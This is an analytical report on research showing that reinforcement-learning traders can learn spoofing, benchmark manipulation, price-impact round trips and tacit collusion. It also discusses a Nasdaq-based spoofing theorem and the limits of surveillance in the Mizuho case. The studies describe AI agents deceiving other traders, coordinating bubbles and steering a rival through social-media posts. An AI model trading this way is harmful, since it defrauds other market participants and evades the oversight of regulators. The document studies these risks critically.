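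The tenth fast trader, the one nearest the exchange, lost less than the others and made money at the two smallest order sizes. When the waiting orders were for 1,500 shares, it lost $101,012 a day, and the ten together lost about $5 million a day. The learning trader collected little more than 2% of that. Nearly all the rest went to the thousand slower traders, who had only taken the other side of the fast traders' mistakes. The manipulator's profit is a poor guide to the damage. With orders for 2,500 shares, the learning trader earned half as much as with 1,500, but the fast traders lost $2 million a day more.

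This program found spoofing by itself in the sense that nobody told it a waiting order could mislead anyone, and its reward contained only trading profit and message charges. But before training any of the learning traders, Byrd had written a spoofing policy with the same inputs and actions and confirmed that it was profitable. The fifth action on the list does in one step what the handwritten spoofer did to keep its bids close to the top of the book. Seven yes-or-no facts allow at most 128 situations, so with six actions the program had at most 768 scores to learn. It could also reach the exchange in 33 nanoseconds, while the fast traders needed at least 21 microseconds, which made it much easier for the program to cancel orders in time.

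Even so, each of the six actions is lawful and ordinary, and a developer could easily write a similar list without thinking of spoofing. If some of the other traders follow the order book, the most profitable way to use those actions may well be to deceive them. Byrd can fairly draw this conclusion from the experiment, whatever the exact profits were.

The contrast between $405 and $120,997 doesn't isolate the effect of cancelling orders, because the restricted program couldn't place waiting orders at all. Byrd's honest policy, which earned $517 a day, never used waiting orders either. A program that Byrd steered away from spoofing still earned about $20,000 a day with the full list of actions, which suggests that waiting orders have some value even without the pattern the detector recognises. A better test would remove only the cancel actions.

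The unrestricted program also had rare but enormous losses. Byrd suspects they came from large orders that were filled before the program could cancel them. Human spoofers run the same risk, and Coscia's programs dealt with it by cancelling as soon as anyone began to fill a large order.

### Losing on the trades to gain on a contract

In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, Megan Shearer, Gabriel Rauterberg and Michael Wellman gave a learning trader a contract outside the market whose value depended on an average of the market's prices. The trader learned to accept losses on trades that moved the average in the contract's favour. This is the same trade-off as spending $20,000 on shares in the last minutes of the day to add $50,000 to a payout.

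The researchers' design did more to produce the result than Byrd's did. Once the contract counts towards the reward, moving the average is one of the most direct ways to increase that reward, and it works without fooling anyone. But firms have good reasons to train a program on the profit from everything they hold, because a program that ignores the firm's other contracts may take risks the firm doesn't want. A firm that does this has recreated the experiment's conditions, possibly without considering benchmarks. The resulting orders would also be harder to recognise as manipulation than those in Byrd's experiment, because they are real purchases that nobody cancels.

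### Profit from price impact alone

Tsaknaki and colleagues model a market with no other traders to deceive. A trade of v units permanently shifts the price by θ|v|^δ, as in the earlier example of buying in small steps and selling in one block. Economists call a round trip from no holdings back to none a dynamic arbitrage if it makes a profit on average from these price shifts alone.

Whether one exists depends on the balance between this permanent shift and a second, temporary cost. A trader who buys v units pays κv more per unit than the previous market price, and a seller receives κv less. If v₁ to v₂₁ are the trades at the 21 steps, with sales counted as negative, and f(v) is the permanent shift with its sign, then

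expected profit = −[f(v₁)(v₂ + … + v₂₁) + f(v₂)(v₃ + … + v₂₁) + … + f(v₂₀)v₂₁] − κ(v₁² + … + v₂₁²).

The first part is the sum of each trade's effect on the price of all later trades. A purchase raises that price, which benefits the trader if the later trades are net sales. The second part is the temporary cost, which grows with the square of each trade's size, so large trades are disproportionately expensive.

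The paper sets θ to 0.0001, κ to 0.0003 and δ to 0.1. Suppose the trader buys 0.2256 units at each of the first 14 steps and sells 0.4512 at each of the last seven.

| | 14 purchases | 7 sales |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each trade | 0.2256 | 0.4512 |
| Permanent shift from each trade | +0.000086 | −0.000092 |
| Average price compared with the start, before temporary costs | +0.00056 | +0.00093 |
| Total temporary cost | 0.00021 | 0.00043 |

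Each sale is twice as large as each purchase but moves the price only about 7% further. The trader therefore sells its 3.16 units for an average of 0.00037 more per unit than it paid, or about 0.00117 in total. Temporary costs take 0.00064 of this, leaving an expected profit of about 0.0005.

Buying more slowly and selling faster is more profitable, up to a point. A plan of eighteen purchases followed by three sales, at its best trade size, has an expected profit of about 0.00104. The profit disappears if the permanent shift is proportional to the size of the trade (δ = 1). The formula then reduces to (θ/2 − κ) times the sum of the squared trades, and with these values of θ and κ every round trip loses money.

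The learning trader did not have the formula and received only its current holding, the time and the price at each step. After 500 training runs, it had settled on buying for 20 steps and selling everything at the last one. The best plan of that kind with equal purchases has an expected profit of about 0.0005, which is also what the trained trader averaged when the market was fairly calm.

Tsaknaki and colleagues compared it with estimating θ, δ and κ from past trades and then calculating the best plan. The results below are average profits over 1,000 test runs. For the estimated plans, the researchers also repeated the whole procedure 100 times. Volatility is the typical size of the random price movement at each step.

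| Volatility | Learning trader, 500 runs | Estimated model, 500 past trades | Estimated model, 5,000 past trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0168 | 0.0011, which could be luck | −0.5942 | −0.4082 |
| 0.0030 | 0.0005 | −0.2562 | 0.0001 |
| 0.0020 | 0.0005 | −0.1071 | 0.0013 |

The learning program did better than the statistician when data were scarce, even though the statistician knew the correct form of the model and the program knew nothing about it. The statistician did worse because the calculation treats the estimates as if they were exact. At the middle level of volatility with 500 past trades, the estimate of δ was 0.79 instead of 0.1, and losses as large as those in the table can only come from trading far too much. With 5,000 past trades and a calm market, the estimates became accurate and the statistician did better than the program. At the middle level of volatility, 5,000 past trades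 were enough to avoid the heavy losses, but only 5% of the repetitions gave a result distinguishable from zero, about as many as chance would produce.

The realistic volatility is 0.0168, which the researchers derived from Microsoft's share price in April 2018. At that level, no method made a profit distinguishable from luck, not even a plan calculated with the true values of all three constants. The two levels at which learning succeeded are about a sixth and an eighth as high. At realistic volatility, a gain of 0.0005 per round trip would take about 30,000 round trips to stand out from the noise. A busy program could make that many, but this one made far fewer in training.

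The model's results also depend heavily on the permanent shift. For the curved response, Tsaknaki and colleagues cite evidence about the immediate effect of individual trades. Part of that effect may fade in real markets, which they leave to future research.

A more awkward problem is that the reward, as the paper prints it, credits the trader with money when it buys and charges it when it sells, the reverse of what happens to its cash. The reward at each step is the price multiplied by the quantity bought, less the temporary cost. Training also gives each reward 1% less weight than the one before it, so a trader credited for buying would earn more reward by buying early and selling late even if its trades had no effect on the price. With the sign reversed, the same discount favours selling first, and the paper's appendix shows that the program then did sell first.

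If the program used the printed formula, its buying phase may have come more from the reward than from any discovery about price impact. The strategy was profitable within the model, because the researchers measured the cash separately in the test runs. But it is doubtful whether the program found the strategy because it was profitable. Training the program in a market with proportional impact, where no round trip is profitable, would help to settle this, but the paper reports no such run.

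### A herd to sell to

Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, put other traders back into the market. Their program traded among 20,000 small investors, each of whom became more likely to buy when the price had risen over the previous five days. The price moved with the square root of the difference between buying and selling. An evolutionary search adjusted the program to maximize a single quantity, the value of its portfolio after 2,000 trading days.

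The resulting cycle lasted about 222 days. The program bought aggressively for 26 days, bought and sold at the same time for 38, sold gradually for 130, and let the price settle for 28. It made money in all 20 tests. The average return was 37.7% over roughly eight years of trading, a modest gain of about 4% a year.

Zhou and colleagues had built a good deal of this into the market. Their rules made small investors chase rising prices and made wash trading, or simultaneous buying and selling, push the price up. To test whether these rules explained the cycle, the researchers switched some of them off. Without the price effect of wash trading, the return rose slightly, from 36.7% to 39.7%. In a simplified set of equations, the cycle continued even after they removed the herd, but it disappeared when they made price impact proportional to the size of the trade.

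These checks are weaker evidence than they seem about whether a program would discover the strategy. In the simulations where wash trading had no effect on price, the researchers did not retrain the program. The simplified equations also took the trader's responses to price and holdings from the already trained program. The tests therefore show that the strategy still works in a changed market, but not that a program trained from scratch in that market would find it.

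The paper does add a second example in which the shape of the price response matters more than any particular victim. Tsaknaki and colleagues found the same in a market without any other traders. A developer who wants to know whether a program might learn open-market manipulation could start by checking whether round trips are profitable in the training market.

### Several speculators, no agreement

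Only one program learned in each of these experiments. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji trained several in the same market. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou 2026) outlines a model with a few speculators who have private information about an asset's value, trend-followers, and arbitrageurs who try to correct the price but have limited means. When good news arrives, the speculators can buy more than the news justifies, wait for the trend-followers to push the price higher, and sell to them before it falls back.

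*Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) traces the idea to De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann, who showed in 1990 that rational speculators may amplify the buying of people who chase rising prices. It then derives a version of the result for learning agents on an exchange where a formula sets the price.

The speculators in Dou's model also need to coordinate, and two things make this difficult. Once the price is far above the asset's value, each speculator does best by selling before the others. And if one speculator spoils the plan before a bubble forms, the others have little way to punish that speculator. Economists have usually assumed that people would need to talk to each other to overcome such problems.

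The simulated speculators learned to manipulate prices together without communicating. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein (2026) compares their rules, which depended on the price, to those he and his co-authors had found in an earlier study of collusion. In that study, each program held back as long as the price stayed within certain limits. If one program traded too aggressively and pushed the price past a limit, the others began to trade aggressively too, and everyone's profits fell. The rules in the manipulation study were more complicated because the programs had to inflate and then deflate a price together.

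Simple Q-learning traders did not behave this way in the same market. The bubbles appeared with programs that had an explicit planning component, which estimates how a trade now will change the situation later. They also required strong trend-following. The designers supplied informed speculators, a crowd to exploit and an algorithm suited to long schemes. The programs found the scheme and a way to enforce it on each other, which is more than programs discovered in most of the other experiments.

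It also raises a difficulty that a lone spoofer doesn't. The speculators exaggerate a price movement that begins with true information, and viewed alone, any one of them might simply be buying on good news. Goldstein concludes that regulators who wait for evidence of communication or intent will miss this kind of conduct.

A milder distortion can arise even without a crowd to sell to. *The Invisible Handshake* (2025) describes a market in which a market maker and a trader both learn. When the two together hold a positive amount of the asset, a higher price raises the value of their combined portfolio, which gives the otherwise opposed programs a shared incentive. The price can then stay too high. The researchers measured the excess by replaying the same sequence of economic shocks without the price impact of trading.

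A learning trader may also have tools outside the order book. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, reports an experiment in which a learning trader controlled a language model that posted on a simulated social feed. The trader learned to steer another trader that relied on the feed's mood, raising its own profit by about 50%. The designers had to supply both the social media account and a trader that would act on its posts. The outcome resembles an old form of manipulation, in which someone spreads talk about a share to trade against those who listen.

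Some studies call a program a "manipulator" even though it has no way to manipulate the market. In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026) trained one on recorded cryptocurrency prices and gave it a bonus for trading often, as a rough stand-in for wash trading and front-running. Its trades could not change the recorded prices, and there were no other traders for it to mislead. The experiment shows how a trader behaves when it earns a bonus for turnover, but not whether one would discover manipulation.

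### From simulated markets to real ones

The program of Aldridge and colleagues also suggests that emergent manipulation requires training in a market that responds to the program's trades. A program can't learn to move prices from a recording, because recorded prices stay the same whatever it does. It needs either a simulator with price impact and reacting traders or continued learning in the real market. A firm that trains its programs only on historical data and then freezes them runs much less risk of this behaviour, though such a program might still happen to trade in a pattern that misleads others.

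Real victims are also more likely than simulated ones to react to their losses. Byrd's fast traders lost about $5 million a day and never changed their rule for reading the order book. A real firm would soon have stopped trading or rewritten its program. Byrd's market also had no broker like Goldman Sachs to cut off the manipulator's account. The profits in these experiments are therefore probably higher than they would be in a real market, especially over long periods.

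Spoofing can also be profitable in real markets. Coscia and the Hungarian traders in *Da Vinci* made money because other traders reacted to their large orders. The simulations show that a program can learn to spoof without a person thinking of it first.

Goldstein is confident that the results carry over to real markets. People may behave differently in the laboratory from the way they do at work, but he argues that algorithms do not, so the findings are "quite credible" as evidence. A larger objection remains, which is that the same algorithm will learn a different strategy in a different market. In the experiments, the speculators' bubbles needed strong trend-following, and the round trips of Tsaknaki and colleagues depended on a particular curve and a calm market. Whether spoofing is the best strategy for a market maker also depends on market conditions.

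*Agentic Trading* (2026) calls simulation of this kind a "hypothesis-generation tool" for studying market dynamics, which seems about right. An experiment can show that a program rewarded only for profit can learn to manipulate, but not how often this will happen. For that reason, *The Agentic Regulator* goes too far in concluding that spoofing by agents "arises often." Some of the research behind it studied spoofers that people had designed, and Byrd checked that spoofing was profitable before training a program that might discover it. Nobody has yet trained learning traders across a broad and realistic range of markets and counted how many turn to manipulation.

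None of these studies documents a case from a real market. Coscia and the traders in *Da Vinci* chose their own strategies. None of the studies covered by *AI Agent Observability in Finance* measured herding or similar trading among AI agents in live markets, or recorded coordination across firms there.

The lack of a known case is weak evidence that there have been none. As Goldstein notes, researchers have no data on which market participants use which algorithms. Even an exchange that can see every order an account places can't tell from those orders alone whether a person designed the strategy or a program learned it. To document a case of emergent manipulation, an investigator would need the trained policy, the reward, and a record of what the developers had asked for, all of which belong to the firm. A firm that found manipulation by its own program and published the finding would give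 a British or European regulator most of the evidence for a civil case against it.

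## When is spoofing the most profitable strategy for a market maker?

Spoofing can be a market maker's best strategy if a lopsided order book changes how fast orders fill, one large order can make the book lopsided, and the market maker doesn't much mind holding shares (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, 2023). The paper's model does not depend on simulated traders. Anyone can check its conditions against exchange data, and the paper does so for six large Nasdaq stocks.

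The model in *Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order-Driven Markets* (Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang, 2020) included spoofing as a ready-made action and balanced its profits against an expected fine. The 2023 model has neither.

### Seven ordinary actions

The market maker's state consists of its holding, q, and the volume imbalance. The holding is negative if the market maker has sold shares it doesn't own. The imbalance is the quantity at the best buy price minus the quantity at the best sell price, divided by the sum of the two. In the model, the book is buy-heavy if the imbalance is above one third, sell-heavy if it is below minus one third, and balanced in between. With 200 shares at the best buy price and 100 at the best sell price, the imbalance is exactly one third, on the border between balanced and buy-heavy.

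At each step, for example every five seconds, the market maker does one of seven things:

- post a small buy order at the best buy price
- post a small sell order at the best sell price
- post a large buy order at the best buy price
- post a large sell order at the best sell price
- buy one unit immediately
- sell one unit immediately
- do nothing

Limit orders last for one step, and whatever has not filled by then disappears. The reward for each step is

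change in wealth − αq²,

where q is the holding after the action and α measures how much the market maker dislikes holding shares. A limit order that fills earns half the spread, the gap between the best buy and sell prices, because it trades half a spread better than the midpoint. Trading immediately costs half the spread. Cisco's spread is about one cent, so a filled order earns half a cent a share. If α is 0.001 cents, one of the values in the paper, holding four units costs 0.016 cents per step.

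In this model, a market maker spoofs by taking two ordinary actions in a row. It places a large order on one side of the book, then an order of either size on the other side at the next step. A market maker with shares to sell would post a large buy order and then a sell order.

In the model, a large order differs from a small one only in its effect on the order book at the next step. A large buy order guarantees that the book will then be buy-heavy, and a large sell order guarantees that it will be sell-heavy. At most one unit of a large order can fill, so it earns exactly what a small order would in the step when it is placed.

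### The two conditions

Let b and s be the probabilities that a buy order and a sell order fill within one step, with the state of the book in brackets. The two main conditions are

b(buy-heavy) < s(buy-heavy)

s(sell-heavy) < b(sell-heavy).

The theorem assumes that a sell order is more likely to fill than a buy order when the book is buy-heavy, and less likely when it is sell-heavy. It also assumes that sell orders fill most often in a buy-heavy book and least often in a sell-heavy one, and that the reverse holds for buy orders.

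To estimate these probabilities, Cartea and colleagues added imaginary one-unit orders to the back of the queue in Nasdaq data for April 2023 and checked whether each would have filled. The results for Cisco at five seconds were as follows.

| | Sell-heavy | Balanced | Buy-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell order fills | 0.0674 | 0.1005 | 0.1768 |
| Buy order fills | 0.1851 | 0.1034 | 0.0713 |

Both conditions hold, since 0.0713 is less than 0.1768 and 0.0674 is less than 0.1851. A sell order is about three quarters more likely to fill when the book is buy-heavy than when it is balanced.

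Suppose the market maker already has shares, the book is sell-heavy, and α is close to zero. Buying more is better than selling, because a buy order is nearly three times as likely to fill and earns the same half-spread. A large buy order makes the book buy-heavy, and selling then becomes better. The two conditions therefore make the best action switch sides each time the book tilts. The paper's figures for how Cisco's book changes from one step to the next allow a comparison over two steps.

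| Orders | Chance the first fills | Chance the second fills | Expected fills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small sell, then small sell | 0.067 | 0.090 | 0.158 |
| Small buy, then a small order on the likelier side | 0.185 | 0.152 | 0.338 |
| Large buy, then a sell | 0.185 | 0.177 | 0.362 |

The gain from making the first buy order large comes entirely from the second fill. It looks modest but recurs. If holding shares cost nothing, a market maker that always posted a small order on the more likely side would average about 99 fills an hour in Cisco, while one that alternated large buy and sell orders would average about 130.

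The table also shows that spoofing is a poor way to sell shares quickly, because over the two steps the spoofer is slightly more likely to buy a unit than to sell one. Coscia avoided this problem by keeping his small order in the book at the same time as the large ones, but this market maker can post only one order at a time.

### Risk tolerance and the spread

Spoofing therefore suits a market maker that can tolerate a larger holding for a while. When the market maker has shares to sell, its best action changes in this order as α rises from zero: small buy order, large buy order, large sell order, small sell order, immediate sale. Some of these may be skipped, depending on the state. Spoofing happens at values of α where a large buy order is best now and a sell order will be best at the next step.

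When a market maker holds one unit and the Cisco book is sell-heavy, a large buy order earns 0.059 cents more on average than a small sell order, but it also adds 0.62α to the expected penalty. If we ignore later steps, the buy order is better whenever α is below about 0.095 cents. With four units in hand, that limit falls to about 0.028 cents, because the penalty grows with the square of the holding.

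Cartea and colleagues prove that spoofing stops altogether above a certain α. For Cisco at five seconds, their formula gives a threshold of about 32 cents, or 32 times the spread. But by their rule of thumb, α must be far smaller than the spread for anyone to make markets at all. A developer therefore can't use this bound to show that a working market maker won't spoof.

A narrower spread also makes spoofing less attractive. Every fill earns less and selling immediately costs less, so the market maker has less reason to risk a limit order. In the model, α and the spread affect the best strategy only through their ratio, so if the spread halves and the fill probabilities stay the same, every cutoff for α halves too. Spoofing is never the best strategy when the spread is zero.

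### The six stocks

The two main conditions held for all six stocks at intervals of five seconds, one second and half a second. The table gives the five-second figures. Its last column shows how many extra shares on the buy side would make the book buy-heavy, calculated from the average queues.

| Stock | Buy-heavy book: buy fills / sell fills | Sell-heavy book: sell fills / buy fills | Shares needed to tilt the book |
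|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.469 / 0.582 | 0.439 / 0.621 | 617 |
| Amazon | 0.420 / 0.567 | 0.416 / 0.559 | 612 |
| Cisco | 0.071 / 0.177 | 0.067 / 0.185 | 2,004 |
| Intel | 0.112 / 0.235 | 0.097 / 0.212 | 3,656 |
| Microsoft | 0.561 / 0.629 | 0.558 / 0.610 | 124 |
| Tesla | 0.605 / 0.673 | 0.605 / 0.668 | 210 |

The original theorem stated that these conditions were enough to guarantee spoofing at some level of risk tolerance. Its 2023 proof assumed that a large buy order always beats a small one over some range of α. This range can be empty, so the latest version of the work, the Oxford doctoral thesis *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges* (García Arenas, 2025), adds requirements to rule that out.

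One condition is that b(sell-heavy) and s(buy-heavy) must be close. If buying in a sell-heavy book were much easier than selling in a buy-heavy one, a market maker with a low α would do better to leave the book sell-heavy and keep buying. Cisco easily meets this condition at five seconds, where the difference is 0.008 and the maximum allowed is about 0.055.

García Arenas reports that the conditions fail in one of the 18 combinations of stock and interval, Microsoft at half a second. The thesis also gives a tighter formula, and applying it to the thesis's published figures produces two more failures, Apple at half a second and Microsoft at one second. The guarantee therefore covers somewhat less than "all six stocks" suggests, though spoofing could still be profitable in those three cases because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

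### When the large order does better if it fills

Most accounts of spoofing treat a fill on the large order as an accident. Cartea and colleagues tested this by calculating the market maker's expected total reward twice, once supposing that the large order had filled and once supposing that it had not. For a market maker with q units, the difference works out as

value if filled − value if unfilled = spread/2 − α(2q + 1) − δD.

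The first term, the half-spread, is the profit on the fill, and the second is the immediate penalty for the extra unit. D is how much the extra unit lowers all later rewards, and δ is the weight on future rewards, 0.95 per step in the paper's calculations. At low values of α, the half-spread outweighs the other two terms. The market maker has bought at the low price and can try to sell at the high price in a buy-heavy book.

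The paper calculates this for a market maker with two units in a sell-heavy book, at five-second steps. For Cisco, the spoofing strategy did better with a fill at lower values of α and without one at higher values. For Amazon, it did better with a fill at every value of α where spoofing was the best strategy.

This is hard to fit under the American ban, which tests for intent to cancel. Every path through Coscia's program ended in cancellation, but the Amazon strategy can also gain when its large order trades. Even if a court treated the program's calculations as somebody's intentions, the test could miss this conduct, although the large order unbalances the order book just as much.

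A prosecutor could reasonably reply that the model allows only one unit to fill, so it doesn't show that the market maker would welcome a fill on the whole order. Tilting an average Cisco order book takes about 2,000 shares, more than seven times the size of a typical new buy order. A trader might be glad to buy a few of those shares and still intend to cancel the rest.

Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024) changed their terms because of this finding. In their slides for a talk, *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, they called the whole family of sequences "quote-based manipulation". They kept "spoofing" for cases where the trader does better if the large order doesn't fill, and called the rest manipulation for a round-trip trade. The thesis uses the same terms. Under these definitions, the Amazon example is manipulation but contains no spoofing.

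One could object that buying at the low price and selling at the high one is simply what market makers do. García Arenas answers that a small order would have earned the same immediate reward, so an honest market maker would have no use for a large one. Within the model, that is right, because the tilt is the only advantage of size. In a real market, a large order can also fill for more shares, so its size alone proves less. (Whether the comparison of filled and unfilled orders can serve as evidence of purpose is a separate matter.)

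### Can one order really tilt the book?

The model's most doubtful assumption is that the order book is still buy-heavy at the next step, after the large buy order has gone. Cartea and colleagues argue that other traders add orders to the heavier side and take time to react when the large order disappears.

The paper's averages for Cisco make this hard to accept at five seconds. In a buy-heavy book, traders post about 292 shares of new buy orders a second and cancel about 260. The buy side therefore gains about 33 shares a second, or 165 in five seconds, far fewer than the roughly 2,000 the market maker has just withdrawn. The sell side gains about 69 shares a second, which pushes the book back towards balance. These averages could hide a burst of imitation just after a large order arrives, but the paper doesn't measure one.

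García Arenas relaxes the assumption by letting the large order sometimes fail to tilt the book. For most of the stocks, the success rate required for the theorem to apply is between 50% and 80%. Cisco requires a higher rate because its book seldom swings from one extreme to the other by itself. The rate must exceed 84% at five seconds and 94% at one second.

A second problem is that the imaginary sell orders filled quickly in books that had become buy-heavy naturally. Some of those books were buy-heavy because few sell orders were waiting, and a new sell order fills sooner when the queue in front of it is short. A spoofer's large buy order doesn't shorten the sell queue. Good news might also have brought in both the waiting buy orders and the traders who bought immediately, and a fake order brings no news. So the rise in fill probability from 0.1005 to 0.1768 probably overstates what a spoofer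 could gain. Measuring the real effect would require large orders placed at random times.

The model also leaves out the risk of being picked off. Its price is equally likely to rise or fall whatever the state of the book, although Cartea and colleagues acknowledge that volume imbalance helps predict real price movements. In a real market, a buy order that fills in a sell-heavy book has often filled because the price is about to drop, but in the model it still earns its half-spread. Including the losses from such drops would make fills on the large order less profitable, so the Amazon result might not hold. García Arenas points to an opposing effect, in which a large buy order that briefly pushed the price up would make the later sale more profitable.

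Other traders in the model never adapt. If many imbalances were fake, traders would presumably pay less attention to them, and the fill probabilities would move closer together. The thesis accepts that the probabilities could keep changing, but notes that one can recheck the conditions at any time. It also cites work by Williams and Skrzypacz in which spoofing persists in equilibrium, where every trader is responding as well as possible to the others.

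Finally, the theorem assumes that training finds the best strategy. Standard methods such as Q-learning do so in theory, given enough experience of a market whose probabilities don't change. But for a single market maker, Cartea and colleagues computed the best strategy directly from the estimated probabilities rather than having a program learn it. Byrd's simulated trader is better evidence that a program can discover spoofing. The model helps explain why spoofing may be profitable for a program given only an ordinary list of actions.

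The thesis tests several other simplifications by giving the market maker a fixed closing time, adding a slight upward trend to the price, allowing orders at three price levels, and letting two units of the large order fill. Manipulation is still the best strategy for some market makers in every version. None of these checks addresses the short queues or the risk of being picked off.

### Two such algorithms in one market

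Cartea and colleagues also put two of these market makers in the same book, one with an α of 0.01 cents and the other with an α of 0.001 cents. When both posted large orders on the same side, the book tilted that way. When they posted them on opposite sides, the effects offset each other. The researchers ignored competition between the two for fills.

Each market maker started with the strategy that was best for it alone, and both then kept learning through Q-learning in each other's presence. The table shows how many spoofing sequences each carried out in 50 five-second steps of Cisco trading.

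| Starting holdings | Each alone | Together, trained separately | Together, after further learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both zero | 25.6 and 29.2 | 29.7 and 29.7 | 22.2 and 29.3 |
| Both four units | 15.3 and 18.3 | 20.5 and 18.9 | 12.8 and 17.9 |
| Four units and minus four | 15.1 and 18.8 | 21.7 and 20.0 | 11.7 and 18.8 |

The "alone" column here corrects what seems to be a misprint. The paper gives two different results, 15.12 and 18.29, for the first market maker trading alone and starting with four units. Reading the row as three results for the first market maker followed by three for the second removes the contradiction. Cartea and colleagues write that a second algorithm reduces spoofing when both start with the same holding, but in the corrected order it increases spoofing from all three starting points.

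After further learning, the first market maker spoofed less, while the second kept spoofing much as it had alone. The paper interprets this as coordination, in which the first exploits tilts that the second creates. At one-second steps, when both started with four units, the first stopped spoofing entirely while the second averaged 13 spoofing sequences. An investigator who looked only for accounts that posted large orders would miss the first market maker, which also benefits from the spoofing.

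The programs in this experiment do learn, but both started from strategies that already spoofed. Exploration was also slow. The chance of a random action started at 100% and would take about 460,000 steps to fall to 1%, or nearly a hundred trading days at five seconds a step. According to the paper, experimenting in a live market is expensive, and firms would do most of the training offline.

### Liquid markets

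A market is liquid if traders can buy or sell a lot quickly without moving the price much. *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied how liquidity affects spoofing in a simulated market with one market maker, one spoofer and 24 ordinary traders, half of whom learned from the order book. The study varied liquidity by changing the spacing of the market maker's orders. In the most liquid of nine versions, the market maker's best buy and sell prices were 16 price units apart, and its further orders were spaced 10 units apart. In the least liquid, these gaps were 256 and 100.

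The spoofer always posted a buy order for 200 units just below the best price, along with an order to sell one unit. The study compared three ways of setting the sell order's price: a fixed rule, a rule tuned by trying many values, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The trained policy therefore learned how to profit from spoofing but could not choose whether to spoof.

Spoofing was much less profitable in the liquid markets and did much less harm to other traders. The spoofers there behaved more like ordinary traders. They also needed to return to the market often, because otherwise their large orders might fill before they could react. Gu and colleagues contrast this result with the grid model of Martínez-Miranda and colleagues, where liquidity helped the spoofer because trades went through faster.

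The Nasdaq figures suggest that liquidity can both help and hinder spoofing. Cisco has a very narrow spread and long queues. A buy-heavy book raises a Cisco sell order's measured chance of filling by 76% over a balanced book, compared with 7% for Tesla. But tilting Cisco's book takes nearly ten times as many shares as tilting Tesla's, and the attempt must succeed much more reliably for the theorem to apply.

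García Arenas suggests that regulators monitor fill probabilities across markets and look most closely where b(sell-heavy) and s(buy-heavy) are high. That would rank Tesla first of the six stocks and Cisco last, even though a spoofer in Cisco has more to gain from a successful tilt. A better ranking would compare the gain from a tilt with the number of shares needed to produce it. The two main conditions alone would hardly narrow the search, since all six stocks met them.

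## Can order records alone show which is which?

Order records can show that an account repeatedly places large orders and withdraws them after trading on the other side, and that a particular explanation for those orders doesn't fit. They seldom show why the orders were placed. An exchange, a bank and the Upper Tribunal all examined orders from the same three traders in the matter decided in *Jorge Lopez Gonzalez & Ors v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025). The exchange asked no further questions after the bank's first reply, the bank could not decide, and the tribunal found deliberate manipulation. A learning algorithm would be even harder to judge, because some of the evidence against the three traders depends on how people trade.

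### Who can see whose orders

An exchange's public data doesn't show who placed each order, so, as Byrd points out, nobody can use it to trace two orders to the same trader. An outsider who sees a large buy order disappear can't tell whether its owner had just sold something, and without that link can't make the case that the order was spoofing.

The exchange knows which member firm sent each order. Eurex, the derivatives exchange in the 2025 case, could also identify individual traders by code. But an exchange usually can't see what the same trader is doing elsewhere, or which client's business an order was supposed to hedge. A broker sees the orders that pass through its systems, which is how Goldman Sachs noticed the traders in *Da Vinci*. A regulator can demand records from all of these firms, but it normally does so only after it suspects something.

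The trading firm is in the best position of all if it keeps the records. Mizuho International, the bank in the 2025 case, recorded its traders' completed futures trades but not their orders. Its monitoring software did not cover futures, so the bank relied on MSUSA, the exchange member that passed on its orders, to watch for abuse. MSUSA raised no alerts during the two months in question.

A firm that keeps only completed trades can't find spoofing, because the misleading orders don't trade. Byrd cites an experiment by Leangarun and colleagues in which a neural network given only completed trades could recognise a pump and dump but not spoofing. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Notice in a nutshell win for FCA in spoofing case* warns traders not to assume that their compliance department approves of their trading because it hasn't objected. The developer of a learning trader should be equally cautious,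 since a lack of objections may only mean that nobody is checking the orders.

### What an alert measures

Surveillance software scans order records and raises an alert when several measurements look suspicious together. *Order and trade data analysis in recent spoofing investigations* (Leonard, Haas and Pegden, 2024) lists the analyses that investigators commonly run. Most can be run on the half-second record, in which one account offered 20 shares, bid for 200, sold the 20 and cancelled the bid.

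| Measurement | Result for the half-second record |
|---|---|
| Size of the large order against the book | 200 shares, when all other buy orders in the sample book add up to 32 |
| One-sidedness of the account's own orders | 200 shares to buy, 20 to sell |
| Distance from the best price | One cent |
| Share filled | All of the small order, none of the large one |
| Time to cancellation | 400 ms after placing the order, 50 ms after the sale |
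| Repetition | One record can't show this |

The spoofer and the market maker get the same result on every line, so any rule that flags one of them flags the other.

An investigator who has thousands of such records and knows what else was happening in the market can tell the two apart. The investigator could pick out the occasions when the account sold its small order and the futures price didn't move. If the account usually cancelled its bid even then, it was trading like the spoofer.

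This is a good test, but it depends on knowing which signals the account responds to. A market maker may follow dozens of related prices, and if the investigator leaves out the one that matters, honest cancellations look unexplained. A single event can also cause both the sale and the cancellation. When the price ticks up, somebody may take the sell order just as its owner decides the bid is out of date. The Mizuho traders' lawyers made this argument. With a learning trader, even the developer may not know which signals drive the cancellations.

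### From an alert to a report

In the EU and the UK, Article 16 of the Market Abuse Regulation requires exchanges, and firms that arrange or execute trades professionally, to run systems for detecting manipulation. They must report suspicious orders, including cancelled ones, to the regulator without delay. They need only a reasonable suspicion to report, so they do not have to decide first whether an account is spoofing.

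Somebody still has to review the alert by looking at the surrounding orders, comparing them with the account's usual trading, searching for a client order or hedge that would explain them, reading the trader's messages and questioning the trader. Mizuho did most of this after Eurex wrote to MSUSA on 26 July 2016 to ask about two episodes from four weeks earlier. In the first, the traders had placed four bids totalling 1,700 contracts, sold 25 contracts a few seconds later, and then immediately cancelled the bids.

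Mizuho's compliance staff interviewed the traders and searched their emails, chats and phone calls. They found nothing incriminating, but the three sat next to each other and could talk without leaving a record. In August, Mizuho told the exchange that the traders had placed the bids to build up a position at an attractive price and to learn which way the market was heading. The compliance staff were more doubtful in their October report. They noted that the large orders usually disappeared within seconds of the small ones trading, but called their overall conclusion "indeterminate". The bank gave two of the traders written warnings for poor management and poor handling of orders, and took no action against the third.

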